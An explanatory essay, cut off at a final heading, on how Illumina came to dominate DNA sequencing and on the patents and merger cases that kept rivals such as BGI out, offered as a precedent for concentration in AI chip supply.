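# Illumina's dominance of DNA sequencing and the end of its core patents as a precedent for concentration in AI compute

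## What is being compared, and how market share is measured

Illumina, based in San Diego, makes DNA sequencers, which are machines that read the order of the chemical letters in DNA. According to press reports from around 2014, it had 70% of the market for these machines, and its sequencers produced over 90% of the world's DNA sequence data. Its core US chemistry patents ended in 2022 and 2023. Several rivals began selling around that time, yet by one estimate Illumina's share of sequencing revenue fell only from 83.8% in 2021 to 77.4% in 2025.

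Nvidia, an American chip designer, leads the market for the chips that train and run AI models. How long that lead lasts matters to governments that want to regulate AI and to buyers of computing power. DNA sequencing is a possible precedent because its dominant supplier, Illumina, lost much of its patent protection, and several years of results are now available. No published work appears to have used Illumina as a precedent for AI compute, so the comparison is untested and relies on evidence gathered about each market for other purposes.

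### The two markets

DNA is a string of four chemical units, or bases, written as A, C, G and T. A human genome has about 3 billion of them. A sequencer reads the bases in a sample of DNA and records them as letters in a computer file. Illumina's machines use a method called sequencing by synthesis. A laboratory cuts the DNA into pieces of a few hundred bases and fixes them to a glass slide called a flow cell. A reaction copies each piece about a thousand times, which makes a spot bright enough to photograph. The machine then builds a matching strand on every piece, one base at a time. Each new base is a reversible terminator, which means it carries a coloured label and a chemical cap that stops the strand from growing after one step. A camera records the colours, a reagent removes the label and cap, and the cycle repeats. Software then works out where the short pieces belong.

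The machines cost up to $1 million each, according to MIT Technology Review's *EmTech* (2014). Most buyers used them for research. Academic and government institutions accounted for 47% of Illumina's revenue in 2011 and the US National Institutes of Health for another 33%, according to Serra's master's project in management, *Illumina* (2014). Hospitals, drug companies and testing firms made up most of the rest.

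An AI accelerator is a chip built to train or run AI models. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model to improve its outputs. Running the finished model is called inference. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does many of these multiplications at once. The biggest buyers are the data centre operators Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as hyperscalers. Google and Amazon also design custom accelerators, mainly for their own data centres. The research group Epoch AI notes that most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use.

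A dominant supplier of such chips matters for governance partly because, without close rivals, it can charge far more than a chip costs to make, and the price helps determine which companies, universities and states can train large models at all. The supplier also controls access, which is the more political matter. When chips are scarce, it chooses whom to serve first, and the government with authority over it can decide who gets any. In October 2025 the US government was reportedly considering whether to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a chip with half the performance of Nvidia's flagship at half the price. The think tank IFP judged in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that approval would depart substantially from an export control strategy of denying powerful AI compute. A decision about one company's product could matter this much only because so few other companies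 make anything comparable.

Sequencing also had an access problem. When Illumina moved to buy Grail, a developer of blood tests for cancer, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, objected in a 2021 complaint. The FTC called Illumina's machines an essential input for such tests and pointed out that Grail's rivals depended on them too.

Concentration also makes rules easier for a regulator to enforce, since there is one company to oversee rather than twenty. But a single accident, court order or bad political decision at that company then affects nearly every user. A policy that relies on one dominant supplier also works only while that supplier stays dominant.

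### Where the 70% and the 90% come from

Later accounts usually date the 70% figure to January 2014. It seems to have spread from MIT Technology Review's *50 Smartest Companies* (2014), a ranking published on 18 February of that year that put Illumina first. Silicon Republic (2014), reporting on the ranking, described Illumina as responsible for 70% of the market for genome-sequencing machines. The figure is probably older. Serra credits a figure of roughly 70% to a 2013 survey by the bank Mizuho Securities and the trade publication GenomeWeb, which put Illumina at 71%, Life Technologies at 16%, Roche at 10% and Pacific Biosciences at 3%. It is unproven whether the magazine used the same survey.

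It is also unclear whether Serra's 70% of the "machines market" is a share of machines or of revenue, and estimates from the same years fit either reading. Fortune (2012) quoted a Morningstar analyst who gave Illumina 60% of a $1.2 billion market. In April 2013 the investment firm Macquarie put it at 64% of $1.1 billion, according to Illumina's *Macquarie Research survey*, a reprinted GenomeWeb article. Those are shares of revenue, and 70% a year later would continue the trend. But Macquarie had also surveyed 50 users, who together had about 191 machines of the four models it counted. Illumina made 131 of those machines, or 69%, though a sample of 50 users is too small to establish which reading is right.

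The 90% figure is easier to trace, and it comes from Illumina. MIT Technology Review printed it without a source on 24 September 2014, in an article based on a conference interview with Francis de Souza, then Illumina's president. Illumina makes the same claim in its promotional material, with the footnote "Data calculations on file", and the FTC repeated the figure in its 2021 Grail complaint. None of these is an independent count, so the 90% is best treated as Illumina's own estimate, made by a method it has not published, though it may well be about right.

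Both figures are from 2014, eight to nine years before the core patents ended, so they describe Illumina under full patent protection and cannot show the effect of the patents ending.

Later figures differ in scope as well as date. In December 2019 the FTC put Illumina's share of the US market for instruments and consumables (the chemicals and flow cells a sequencer uses up in each run) at over 90%. Axios' *There's a new competition for faster, cheaper DNA sequencing* (2022) reported an estimated 80% of the world market. The gap between the two figures may mainly reflect the difference between the US and world markets, rather than a decline over those three years.

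### Units, revenue and output

A vendor's share can be a share of machines, of the money customers spend, or of what the machines produce. The two figures from 2014 show how far apart these can lie. Suppose that 70% really is a share of machines, that each rival machine produces one unit of data a year, and that each Illumina machine produces *k* units. Illumina's share of the data is then

0.7*k* / (0.7*k* + 0.3) = 0.9,

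which gives *k* ≈ 3.9. The average Illumina machine would have produced nearly four times as much data as the average rival machine. If the 70% is a share of revenue, the same sum says that a dollar spent with Illumina went with 3.9 times as much data as a dollar spent elsewhere. The result is sensitive to the output figure: at 95% of the data instead of 90%, *k* would be 8.1.

A ratio of that size is plausible, because a plain count gives every machine the same weight even though they differed widely in size and price. Serra lists Illumina's small MiSeq at $128,000 and its largest machine of 2014 at $1 million, sold only in sets of ten.

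In the 2012 market for small desktop sequencers, share of units differed from share of revenue. Bio-IT World's *Ion Torrent Edges Illumina in Sales Battle of Benchtop Sequencers* (2013) reports Macquarie's estimates that Ion Torrent, a brand of Life Technologies, had about 62% of the machines but only 53% of the year's desktop revenue. Illumina's MiSeq had 38% of the machines. The Proton, one of Ion Torrent's two models, made up 8% of the machines and about 17% of the revenue.

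Timing accounts for some of that gap. The 62% is a share of all machines placed up to then (about 1,600 of Ion Torrent's older model, the PGM, and 230 Protons, against 1,100 MiSeqs), while the revenue is for 2012 alone. The MiSeq equalled or outsold the PGM in every quarter of 2012, but it still had fewer machines in place because the PGM had launched earlier. A vendor's installed base, meaning all its machines in customers' hands, therefore lags behind its sales, and an incumbent can still look secure by installed base after it has begun to fall behind in sales.

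In sequencing, the lag also affects revenue. Consumables brought in 62% of Illumina's revenue in 2013 and instruments only 26%, according to Serra. Only Illumina's own consumables work in its machines, so a laboratory that buys a rival's sequencer but still runs its old one keeps paying Illumina. An accelerator uses no consumables except electricity, which its owner buys from another company, so a chip designer's revenue depends much more on this year's sales.

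The closest equivalent to a share of output for AI chips is a share of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures capacity in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. It divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. The seventh version of Google's TPU, a custom accelerator, can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

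H100-equivalents measure theoretical capacity, whereas the 90% for Illumina refers to data that its machines produced. A chip counts the same whether it is busy, idle or not yet installed, and its real performance can differ from its specification. Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals mostly span a factor of about two, and its estimates are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon's Trainium. A change of a few percentage points in any company's share is therefore too small to distinguish from estimation error.

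Revenue share is even harder to measure. Google and Amazon did not sell their chips directly, so Epoch AI values those chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. It values Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. For example, if Nvidia sold 100 chips at $30,000 each and Google procured 100 equally fast ones at $10,000 each, Nvidia would have half the capacity but three quarters of the spending. Epoch AI plans to change this method once Google sells TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, starting in 2026. Some of any later rise in Google's share of spending could come from that change alone.

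Sales of AI computing capacity have grown so fast that, as Epoch AI points out, chips shipped within the past two years would account for most of the world's capacity even if no chip ever wore out. A rival that won a large share of new sales would therefore soon hold a large share of all capacity. Illumina's challengers lacked this advantage because the number of sequencing machines did not grow on the same scale.

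Output can also be divided by who owns the machines rather than who made them. Serra cites an estimate that BGI, a Chinese sequencing centre, produced 25% of the world's genomic data, and BGI was at the time the largest owner of Illumina's HiSeq machines. Much of that data could therefore count towards both Illumina's share and BGI's. Nvidia's share of accelerators and a hyperscaler's share of computing capacity overlap in the same way.

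### Patents, concentration and contestability

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention. In the United States the right normally runs for 20 years from the filing of the application. Examination takes up part of that term, though the patent office can add some time back for its own delays. A patent holds only in the country that granted it and covers only what its claims describe. A complicated product has many patents, and later ones on improved enzymes, dyes or optics can stay in force after the oldest expire. Expiry dates are public, so both rivals and the incumbent can prepare years ahead.

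Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. The 2013 shares that Serra gives yield 71² + 16² + 10² + 3² = 5,406, and the merger guidelines that US authorities issued in 2023 classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Serra's own measure, the combined share of the four largest firms, is about 100% here, but it would be the same if each had a quarter of the market. The HHI distinguishes these cases because squaring gives larger firms more weight. It still depends on how market share is measured. Computed on data output, with Illumina at 90%, it would be at least 8,100.

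A high index does not prove that a firm can charge what it likes. According to the theory of contestable markets, which the economist William Baumol developed with John Panzar and Robert Willig around 1982, even a monopolist has to keep prices down to cost if its market is contestable. In Baumol's strict sense, this means that a newcomer can enter on equal terms with the incumbent and leave again without losing money. Any excess profit then attracts a rival, who undercuts the incumbent, takes the profit and leaves before the incumbent can respond.

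Neither market is close to contestable in the strict sense. Illumina spent $507 million on research and development in two years, as Xconomy's *The $1K Genome?* (2014) reported, and an entrant that spent that much and failed could not sell the research for what it had cost. Customers also face switching costs, which are the money, time and risk involved in moving to another vendor. For a sequencing laboratory, Serra names retraining staff, rearranging the workflow and giving up accumulated experience. For an AI developer, the main switching cost comes from software written for one maker's chips. Both markets can therefore be called contestable only in a looser sense, in which rivals can enter at a cost and the prospect of entry restrains the incumbent to some degree.

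### Entry, price response, share shift

That looser sense can be tested by looking for three results that can be observed separately. *Entry* means that a rival starts selling a product that customers can use instead of the incumbent's; an announcement or a prototype does not count. *Price response* means that the incumbent cuts prices or improves its product because of the rival. *Share shift* means that many customers switch, measured by revenue or output in the same market before and after.

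Each can happen without the next. Ion Torrent entered the desktop market before the MiSeq and led in number of machines by early 2013. Illumina responded by discounting the MiSeq by 15% and expanding its sales force by 25%. By Serra's figures, Life Technologies' share of the whole sequencing market then fell from 24% in 2012 to 16% in 2013, while Illumina's rose from 66% to 71%. Entry had brought customers a cheaper machine without reducing Illumina's share of the whole market.

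Price response is the hardest of the three to establish, because sequencing and computing both get cheaper with or without a challenger. The timing of a price cut and testimony from people in the field help. In September 2022, during a run of launches by competitors, Illumina unveiled instruments that it said would cut the cost of sequencing a genome. Jay Shendure, a genome scientist at the University of Washington, told Axios, "It's Illumina's response to the competition." But an improvement already planned for that month would have looked much the same from outside.

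## How Illumina came to dominate DNA sequencing

When those rivals launched in 2022, Illumina had been the largest supplier of DNA sequencers for about fourteen years. It acquired the chemistry behind that position in 2007 by buying Solexa, a company in Cambridge, England, that had begun selling a sequencer the year before. Another company had been selling a machine of the same generation since 2005, so being first does not explain Illumina's early lead. Patents do not explain it either, because the main rivals had their own methods and were free to sell them.

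### The chemistry, step by step

Illumina's method adapts one that the British biochemist Frederick Sanger introduced in 1977. Sanger copied a strand of DNA in a mixture that contained a few altered bases. Tsai (2024) explains in *The Invention of Next-Generation Sequencing* that these bases lack the chemical group to which the next base would attach, so a copy that takes one up permanently stops growing. Among many copies, some stop at every position, so sorting them by length and identifying the last base of each gives the sequence. Sanger machines did most of the sequencing for the Human Genome Project, which finished in 2003 at an estimated cost of $2.7 billion, according to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in *Anticipated acquisition by Illumina, Inc. of Pacific Biosciences of California, Inc* (2019).

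In Solexa's version the stop is temporary, because a reversible terminator still has its attachment point, covered by a removable cap. Before reading the DNA, the laboratory breaks it up and attaches short known sequences called adapters to both ends of each piece. The flow cell carries short strands that match the adapters, so each piece sticks at one spot. An enzyme copies the piece, the copy bends over and attaches to a neighbouring strand, and the enzyme copies it again. This "bridge" copying continues until the spot holds a cluster of identical strands.

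In each cycle, the machine supplies all four capped and labelled bases at once, and an enzyme attaches the one that pairs with the next position on each strand. The machine washes away the unattached bases, photographs the clusters, and removes the labels and caps before the next cycle.

The strands in a cluster have to stay in step because the camera records only their combined colour. In every cycle, a few strands fall out of step because they miss a base or keep their cap. If a strand stays in step with probability *p* per cycle, the share still in step after *n* cycles is *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.998, 74% of the strands are in step after 150 cycles and 55% after 300. With *p* = 0.99, only 22% are in step after 150, and the colours blur together. Small improvements to the enzyme or the cap can therefore make reads much longer, but even good chemistry works for only a few hundred bases.

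This is why Illumina's method is called short-read sequencing. Pacific Biosciences (PacBio) and the British company Oxford Nanopore sell long-read machines, which read thousands of bases or more from a single molecule. Long reads are easier to assemble and reveal large rearrangements of DNA that short reads often miss, but they have cost more.

The great strength of the short-read method is scale. One round of chemistry serves every cluster on the flow cell, whether there are a million or several billion, so packing the clusters more densely yields more data in much the same time. According to the FTC's opinion on the Grail merger, attached to Illumina and GRAIL's *Petition for Review* (2023), Illumina's largest flow cell held 10 billion fragments, and the machine could read each from both ends in a 44-hour run. At 150 bases from each end, that is 3 trillion bases. Laboratories usually read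 each of the 3 billion bases in a human genome some 30 times to catch errors, which comes to about 90 billion bases per person, so one flow cell could cover about 33 people.

### The early rivals

Before 2007 Illumina sold microarrays, chips that test DNA for known variants but do not sequence it. That year it bought Solexa, which made a sequencing machine, for about $600 million in shares. The machine's reads were only a few dozen bases long at first, but each run produced many millions of them.

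The sequencer of 2005 came from 454 Life Sciences, which Roche, the Swiss drug and diagnostics company, bought in 2007. The machine added one type of base at a time, without caps, and measured a flash of light, which was brighter if a strand took up several identical bases in a row. Five identical bases were hard to tell from six, so 454 made errors where a base repeated. Its reads were several times longer than Solexa's, which suited unfamiliar genomes, but it produced far fewer of them and each base cost more. Its advantage in read length shrank as Illumina's reads got longer, and in 2013 Roche announced that it would close the business.

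Applied Biosystems, the leading maker of Sanger machines, sold a system called SOLiD. It read DNA by attaching short labelled probes, and each colour stood for a combination of two neighbouring bases. This helped catch errors, but the reads stayed short, and much of the available software could not directly use the output, which was a string of colours. Thermo Fisher, a large American maker of laboratory equipment, acquired the line in 2014 and later stopped actively marketing it.

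Ion Torrent, the early leader in desktop machines, lasted longer. Its chips detect the slight change in acidity when a strand takes up a base, so they need no labels or camera. The machines were cheap and fast, but like 454's, they had difficulty with repeated bases. They also could not match Illumina's output. By 2022 the largest produced 130 million reads per run, while a single Illumina flow cell could hold about 77 times as many fragments. Ion Torrent survived by specialising in tests that read only selected genes, mainly for clinical use. The CMA cites an estimate of about 4,500 Ion Torrent machines in use worldwide, and it put Thermo Fisher's share of the 2018 market at 10% to 20%.

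Complete Genomics sold no machines and instead sequenced whole human genomes for customers who sent in samples. This excluded laboratories that wanted to control their own work or to sequence anything other than whole human genomes, and falling prices for Illumina's machines limited what the company could charge. BGI bought Complete Genomics in 2013 and two years later launched its first sequencer based on the company's technology.

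These technical weaknesses are the usual explanation for the failures, but nobody seems to have tested it against customers' choices. The CMA records what happened to each company but gives few reasons. Lack of money probably didn't cause 454 and SOLiD to fail, since their owners were larger than Illumina.

### Roche's bid and the HiSeq X Ten

In January 2012 Roche offered about $5.7 billion for Illumina, and in March it raised the offer to about $6.8 billion. Illumina's board rejected both bids as too low. In April the shareholders voted down Roche's candidates for the board, and Roche gave up. Roche already owned a competing sequencer, 454, so its willingness to pay $6.8 billion for the market leader suggests that 454's prospects were poor. By July 2019 the stock market valued Illumina at about $54 billion, eight times Roche's final offer. Roche did not return with a new sequencer, based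 on a different method, until 2026.

The fight also produced a widely used estimate of Illumina's early share. The CMA reports that Illumina had 75% of revenue from the new generation of sequencers by 2010, citing a presentation that Illumina filed for its shareholders in 2012. Illumina was then trying to persuade them that the company was worth more than Roche would pay. Outside estimates for 2012 were lower, at 60% to 66%, although some may have covered a broader market. Illumina was well ahead by 2010, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

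In January 2014 Illumina announced the HiSeq X Ten, which it sold only as a set of ten machines for $10 million. At first it allowed buyers to use them only to sequence whole human genomes. Illumina put the cost at about $1,000 per genome, including chemicals, sample preparation and wear on the machines.

Only a very large laboratory could reach that price. A $10 million set could process about 18,000 genomes a year, so over four years at full use the machines cost $139 per genome. A laboratory with a tenth of that workload would pay $1,389 per genome for the machines alone. The first buyers were the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, the Garvan Institute in Sydney and Macrogen, a South Korean sequencing company.

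The restrictions let Illumina cut the price of human genomes without offering the same saving to customers who used its other machines for other work. The CMA later cited a ten-instrument minimum purchase with limits on use as behaviour consistent with market power. It did not name the product, but the description fits the X Ten. Illumina replied that less restrictive versions were available, but the CMA said this did not show that an equivalent had been on sale at the same time.

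By 2018 Illumina had about 13,000 instruments in use and annual revenue of $3.3 billion. QIAGEN, a German-Dutch company, bought a sequencing developer in 2012 and launched a clinical sequencer in 2015, but it had placed only about 130 by the end of 2017. In October 2019 it suspended sequencer development and announced a partnership with Illumina the same day.

### What won the lead and what kept it

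It is easier to tell when each cause of Illumina's dominance operated than how much it contributed. Up to about 2010, better machines are the most plausible explanation, because Illumina did not yet have a large installed base and sold mainly to researchers rather than to clinical laboratories. Direct evidence for this explanation is limited. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of sequencing since 2001, and its figures drop steeply when laboratories adopted the new generation of machines. But the figures combine results from all the machines the laboratories used, so they cannot show that Illumina's machines improved faster than the competing SOLiD machines.

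For later years, the same figures show that the cost of a human genome fell from about $5,000 to slightly above $1,000 in mid-2015 and then stayed roughly flat for four years. Illumina objected that the figures were total costs at particular institutions, including labour and overheads, and did not reflect sequencing on its latest instrument. The CMA replied that the institute's cost per million bases followed the same pattern. It added that Illumina used the data on its own website, in a chart that stopped at the start of 2016.

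Those four years apparently did not hurt Illumina, which suggests it did not need constant price cuts to hold its position. One reason is that it began so far ahead. PacBio cut the cost of the chemicals for an accurate human genome from $360,000 in 2015 to $6,750 in 2019, a much faster improvement than Illumina's, but was still several times more expensive. Illumina could also outspend its rivals. It put about 20% of its revenue into research and development, or some $660 million in 2018, while PacBio spent 70% to 80% of its revenue, which came to about $60 million.

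Consumables helped pay for that research and made it harder for a rival to win customers who already owned an Illumina machine. Suppose a laboratory spends $500,000 a year on Illumina's chemicals, and a rival offers an equally good machine for $1 million that will last five years. The new machine costs $200,000 a year, so the rival has to sell its chemicals for $300,000 a year, a 40% discount, to match what the laboratory already spends. The disadvantage disappears when the old machine needs replacing, which Illumina said happened every four to six years. The CMA considered that this cycle works much like a contract of the same length, because a newcomer can compete for each customer only at intervals. Volume discounts gave laboratories another reason to buy everything from one supplier.

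It is harder to assess how much software and laboratory routines kept customers with Illumina. Illumina and PacBio told the CMA that switching required little beyond the new instrument and two to five days of training. Customers disagreed, citing sample preparation, the checking of new chemicals, and analysis software built for one kind of data. One laboratory that prepared its samples with robots said that leaving Illumina would be a "process of years". Illumina pointed out that its own new machines also require new routines, but the CMA answered that a company can design its products to make upgrading easier than leaving. The customers' accounts are anonymous and include few cost figures, and some large laboratories did use several suppliers. So these barriers were real, but probably not decisive for the biggest and most capable buyers.

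Reputation also favored Illumina, because researchers often waited for independent results before buying a newcomer's machines. The newcomer had to place machines with leading laboratories and wait for them to publish, but these laboratories also had the most invested in their existing routines.

The evidence on clinical tests is much stronger, partly because witnesses gave it under oath in the Grail case. A company that develops a test has to prove that it works on a particular sequencer. To change sequencers, it must redesign the test, retrain its technicians, repeat the validation, run clinical samples and possibly obtain new regulatory approval. The Commission's opinion put the cost in the millions of dollars and the time in years. Grail acknowledged that switching would be "very costly". Francis deSouza, then Illumina's chief executive, testified that clinical customers commonly waited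 years before adopting a new sequencer. The need for validation became a strong protection for Illumina as sequencing moved from research into medicine, but it cannot explain the company's rise, because few such tests existed at the time.

Patents also kept out close substitutes, above all BGI's machines in the United States, and the Commission cited evidence that Illumina's patent claims had forced QIAGEN out of the US market. Tsai counts patents, licensing and "aggressive litigation" among the drivers of Illumina's success, together with private funding and a focus on commercial potential. Yet 454, SOLiD and Ion Torrent all lost in the market even though patents had not kept them out of it.

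### The PacBio merger

In November 2018 Illumina agreed to buy PacBio for $1.2 billion, 71% above its market price. The deal led competition authorities in Britain and the United States to examine Illumina's position in detail.

The CMA provisionally found in October 2019 that Illumina had substantial market power, with about 80% of sales worldwide and 90% in the UK. Illumina itself said that a new sequencing technology took more than eight years on average to develop and bring to market, and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. PacBio told the CMA that competing directly with an established technology was usually "fruitless" without very large funds, and that newcomers normally had to start in a niche. The CMA also named nine earlier ventures that had stopped development or left the market.

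In December the FTC's *Complaint* went further and called Illumina a monopolist. It alleged that Illumina's US share had exceeded 80% since at least 2013 and 90% since 2015, and that only one company, Oxford Nanopore, had entered the market since 2013 and stayed. It also alleged that Illumina's price increases had been profitable and had not driven customers to other systems, which is close to how economists define market power. Customers told the CMA that Illumina had raised prices faster than inflation on products that had not changed. Illumina replied that raising prices was its standard practice, which suggests it was not very worried about competitors.

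Illumina denied that the barriers to entry were significant. It argued that sequencing's growth attracted investment, that newcomers could adapt basic methods already in the public domain, and that long and short reads mostly served different purposes. Illumina and PacBio named 24 companies they thought were planning to launch sequencers. In its *Summary of Provisional findings* (2019), the CMA judged that most were not close to bringing a product to market and that the more advanced ones might remain in niches. In *Provisional Findings Response*, an outside commenter, Baker, objected that the CMA assumed PacBio would do well but judged other companies only on their current products. Several new sequencers went on sale about three years later, which gives the objection some support.

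Some third parties suspected another motive for the deal. They suggested that PacBio's patents would give Illumina protected technology for longer, because some of Illumina's own patents were nearing expiry, according to the CMA's first decision on the merger in June 2019. Illumina and PacBio answered that no PacBio patent covered Illumina's systems and that the merger could not extend any patent's term.

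The companies abandoned the merger on 2 January 2020 (Sullivan & Cromwell, *Biopharma Mergers Remain in Global Antitrust Spotlight*), before the CMA had finalised its provisional findings or the FTC's allegations had been tried.

### The Grail case

The Grail case produced firmer findings about a narrower market. Illumina had founded Grail and spun it off in 2016, according to Justia's *Illumina v. FTC* (2023). In September 2020 it agreed to buy Grail back for $8 billion, and it completed the purchase in August 2021 while US and European authorities were still contesting it. Grail and its competitors were developing blood tests that look for rare fragments of tumour DNA among vast numbers of normal ones. These tests need a sequencer that reads very many short fragments cheaply and accurately. Long-read machines are unsuitable because the fragments are short.

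The FTC's administrative judge, Michael Chappell, dismissed the case in September 2022 because he did not think harm to competition was likely, but he found that only Illumina's machines met the test developers' needs. The Commission agreed with that finding when it reversed his decision in March 2023 and ordered Illumina to sell Grail. In December the Fifth Circuit (2023), a US appeals court, also wrote that all the tests in development relied on Illumina and that "there were no available alternatives".

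Illumina's main defence was a contract it called the Open Offer. From March 2021, any US company developing cancer tests for profit could secure continued supply on standard terms. The appeals court found enough evidence to support the Commission's case, but held that the Commission had applied too strict a test to the offer and sent the matter back. Two days later Illumina announced that it would divest Grail, and it completed the separation in June 2024.

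The European Commission had prohibited the merger in September 2022. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The European Commission prohibits and plans to unwind Illumina's acquisition of Grail* reports that the Commission found no credible alternative to Illumina in the short to medium term, and contrasts this with the CMA's 2019 view that Illumina did compete with other suppliers. The two views are compatible, because the CMA had considered sequencing of all kinds, where a less powerful machine is often good enough. The EU's courts never settled the question of market power. In July 2022 the General Court upheld the Commission's right to review the deal, but the Court of Justice overturned that ruling in September 2024. Grail had no European sales, and Cleary Gottlieb's *Illumina GRAIL EC blocks transaction* notes that the deal had been too small to require notification at EU or national level.

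Illumina also argued in the American case that its customers would soon have alternatives, above all BGI. Court orders barred BGI from selling its sequencers in the United States because they infringed Illumina's patents, and Illumina said that BGI would enter once those patents expired in 2022 and 2023. The FTC's trial staff replied in a June 2022 brief that it was "far from clear that BGI would enter even in 2023" (FTC 2022). Illumina had other patents it could assert, some of which ran until 2027, and test developers doubted BGI's quality and reliability. The staff also pointed out that in February Illumina had described BGI's system to another court as "unproven and immature".

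The legal part of that argument soon became much weaker. Illumina and BGI settled their US patent disputes on 14 July. In *Respondents' Motion to Reopen the Record and Admit One Additional Exhibit* (2022), Illumina and Grail told the judge that BGI could sell one version of its chemistry from 29 August 2022 and the other from 1 January 2023.

The Commission still did not regard BGI as a realistic alternative in March 2023. The patent truce ran only until October 2025, and in October 2022 the US Defense Department had put BGI on its list of Chinese military companies. Test developers were also reluctant to depend on a Chinese supplier or to let it handle patients' data. Other new machines would need years of testing before developers could rely on them. The Commission therefore concluded in its opinion that Illumina's "dominance is sustainable". The last court order against BGI had lapsed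 three months earlier, and the Commission's conclusion rested more on customers' reluctance to use rivals' machines than on legal barriers to selling them.

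## Illumina's patents and the fight to keep BGI out of the United States

The orders against BGI rested on five US patents. These did not all end at once, so BGI's two chemistries became legal to sell in the United States about four months apart. The main European patents lasted until August 2023. These US and European patents all covered a single invention. Illumina still holds more than a thousand other US patents, and in 2025 it sued another rival, Element Biosciences, over five of them.

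### What the patents covered

The invention was the cap on Illumina's reversible terminators. A good cap is hard to design because the enzyme that builds the strand has to accept a base carrying the cap, and the cap then has to come off quickly on nearly every strand without damaging the DNA.

Solexa's solution was the azidomethyl group, a carbon atom with a chain of three nitrogen atoms. It is small, and a mild reagent removes it, leaving a normal attachment point. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, two of the five US patents claimed capped bases as molecules, and three claimed methods of making or using them. A claim to a molecule is usually stronger, because it covers anyone who makes, sells or uses the molecule for any purpose. The difference matters less for capped bases, which have little use outside the sequencing method.

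BGI's sequencers are made by its affiliate MGI. The machines copy each piece of DNA into a tiny ball instead of a flat cluster, but like Illumina's, they read it with azidomethyl-capped bases. In MGI's older chemistry, StandardMPS, each base carries its own dye. In CoolMPS the bases have no dye, and the machine adds fluorescent antibodies, each of which binds to one of the four bases. CoolMPS therefore avoided at least one patent on dyed bases, but it still needed the azidomethyl cap.

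Illumina did not own the idea of a reversible terminator, and chemists had published other caps. But a company that changes the cap also has to find or engineer an enzyme that accepts it and make the whole cycle reliable again. BGI replaced the dye and kept the cap, which suggests the cap was harder to replace.

### The California case

Illumina sued BGI in the federal court for Northern California on 27 June 2019, alleging that StandardMPS infringed two patents, known by the last three digits of their numbers as the '537 and the '200. On 27 February 2020, Illumina filed a second suit, alleging that CoolMPS infringed the '444, '973 and '025 patents. Judge William Orrick took both cases.

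In 2020, before the trial, Orrick granted a preliminary injunction against BGI. A court can impose this kind of temporary ban if the patent owner is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair. Wilson Sonsini dates the injunction to 23 September, but the trade publication G2 Intelligence dates it to June. June fits better with the damages the jury later awarded, which covered infringement from early 2014 through June 2020, according to the post-trial order in vLex's *Illumina Inc v BGI*.

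BGI had its own patent claim in the case, but Orrick ruled for Illumina on it in September 2021, before the trial (*Illumina, Inc. et al v. BGI Genomics Co., Ltd et al*, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021).

At trial in November 2021, BGI argued, among other defences, that the patents were obvious, meaning that a skilled chemist could have reached the inventions from published work. On 30 November the jury agreed about the '444 and '025 patents, which claimed molecules, but not about the three method patents. It found that BGI had wilfully infringed the method patents and owed $8 million.

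The $8 million award was very little money for Illumina. K&L Gates' *Delaware Jury Awards US$334 Million in DNA Sequencing Patent Trial* puts the company's annual revenue at $4.5 billion, or about $8 million every sixteen hours. Patent damages depend largely on how much business the infringer did, so the award suggests that BGI had done little in the United States. The ban on sales was worth far more to Illumina than the damages.

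Orrick made the ban permanent on 27 March 2022, as Medtech Insight's *Illumina Wins Injunction Keeping BGI Sequencers Off US Market* reports. He upheld the $8 million but refused to triple it for wilfulness, and he left the '444 patent invalid. G2 Intelligence reports that he reversed the jury on a patent for "Labeled nucleotides", apparently the '025. The ban would last only until the patents expired, which for some was five months away. In the meantime, BGI could advertise its machines but not sell them.

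| US patent | What it claimed | BGI chemistry accused | Result after March 2022 | End of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| '537 | Method | StandardMPS | Valid and infringed | By January 2023 |
| '200 | Method | StandardMPS | Valid and infringed | By January 2023 |
| '973 | Method | CoolMPS | Valid and infringed | August 2022 |
| '025 | Capped base | CoolMPS | Invalid according to the jury; apparently restored by the judge | August 2022 |
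| '444 | Capped base | CoolMPS | Invalid | Would have been June 2023 |

The '444 patent would have lasted longer than the others, probably because the patent office had added more time to it for delays. MGI announced that defeating the patent let it sell CoolMPS ten months earlier. That is correct, but BGI could have sold StandardMPS from January 2023 anyway. The verdict therefore brought BGI's first legal sale forward by only about four months, unless Illumina would have asserted the '444 patent against StandardMPS too.

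If the preliminary injunction dates from June 2020, court orders kept CoolMPS off the US market for about 26 months and StandardMPS for about 30. The patents may also have deterred BGI from selling there before then, but that effect is much harder to measure.

### The same invention in Europe

The American rulings did not apply abroad, so Illumina had to bring separate cases elsewhere. By January 2021 courts in Germany, Spain, Finland and Sweden had issued injunctions against BGI, according to Illumina, and cases were pending in seven more places, including France, Italy and Hong Kong.

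The High Court in London issued the fullest European ruling that month, on five patents Illumina had asserted. Bird & Bird's *Illumina v MGI* explains that three covered azidomethyl caps. The fourth covered ascorbic acid (vitamin C) in the liquid that surrounds the DNA during imaging, and the fifth covered a base joined to a dye by a removable linker. The judge upheld all but the ascorbic acid patent. He found that both BGI chemistries infringed the three cap patents and that StandardMPS also infringed the dyed-base patent. K&L Gates reports that a British appeals court upheld the ruling in December 2021.

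The English judge upheld patents on the azidomethyl cap ten months before the California jury found two patents on azidomethyl-capped bases obvious. The claims and the legal tests were different, so both decisions can be correct. But a company planning to enter either market could not have known how its court would rule.

The European end dates are easier to work out because the patent office there doesn't extend the usual 20-year term to make up for delays. Solexa filed the international application behind the three cap patents in August 2003, so they ended in August 2023, a year after CoolMPS became legal in the United States. The dyed-base patent comes from a 2007 application and can last until 2027. A patent could therefore still cover StandardMPS in Europe after the cap itself had become free to use.

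### The verdict against Illumina

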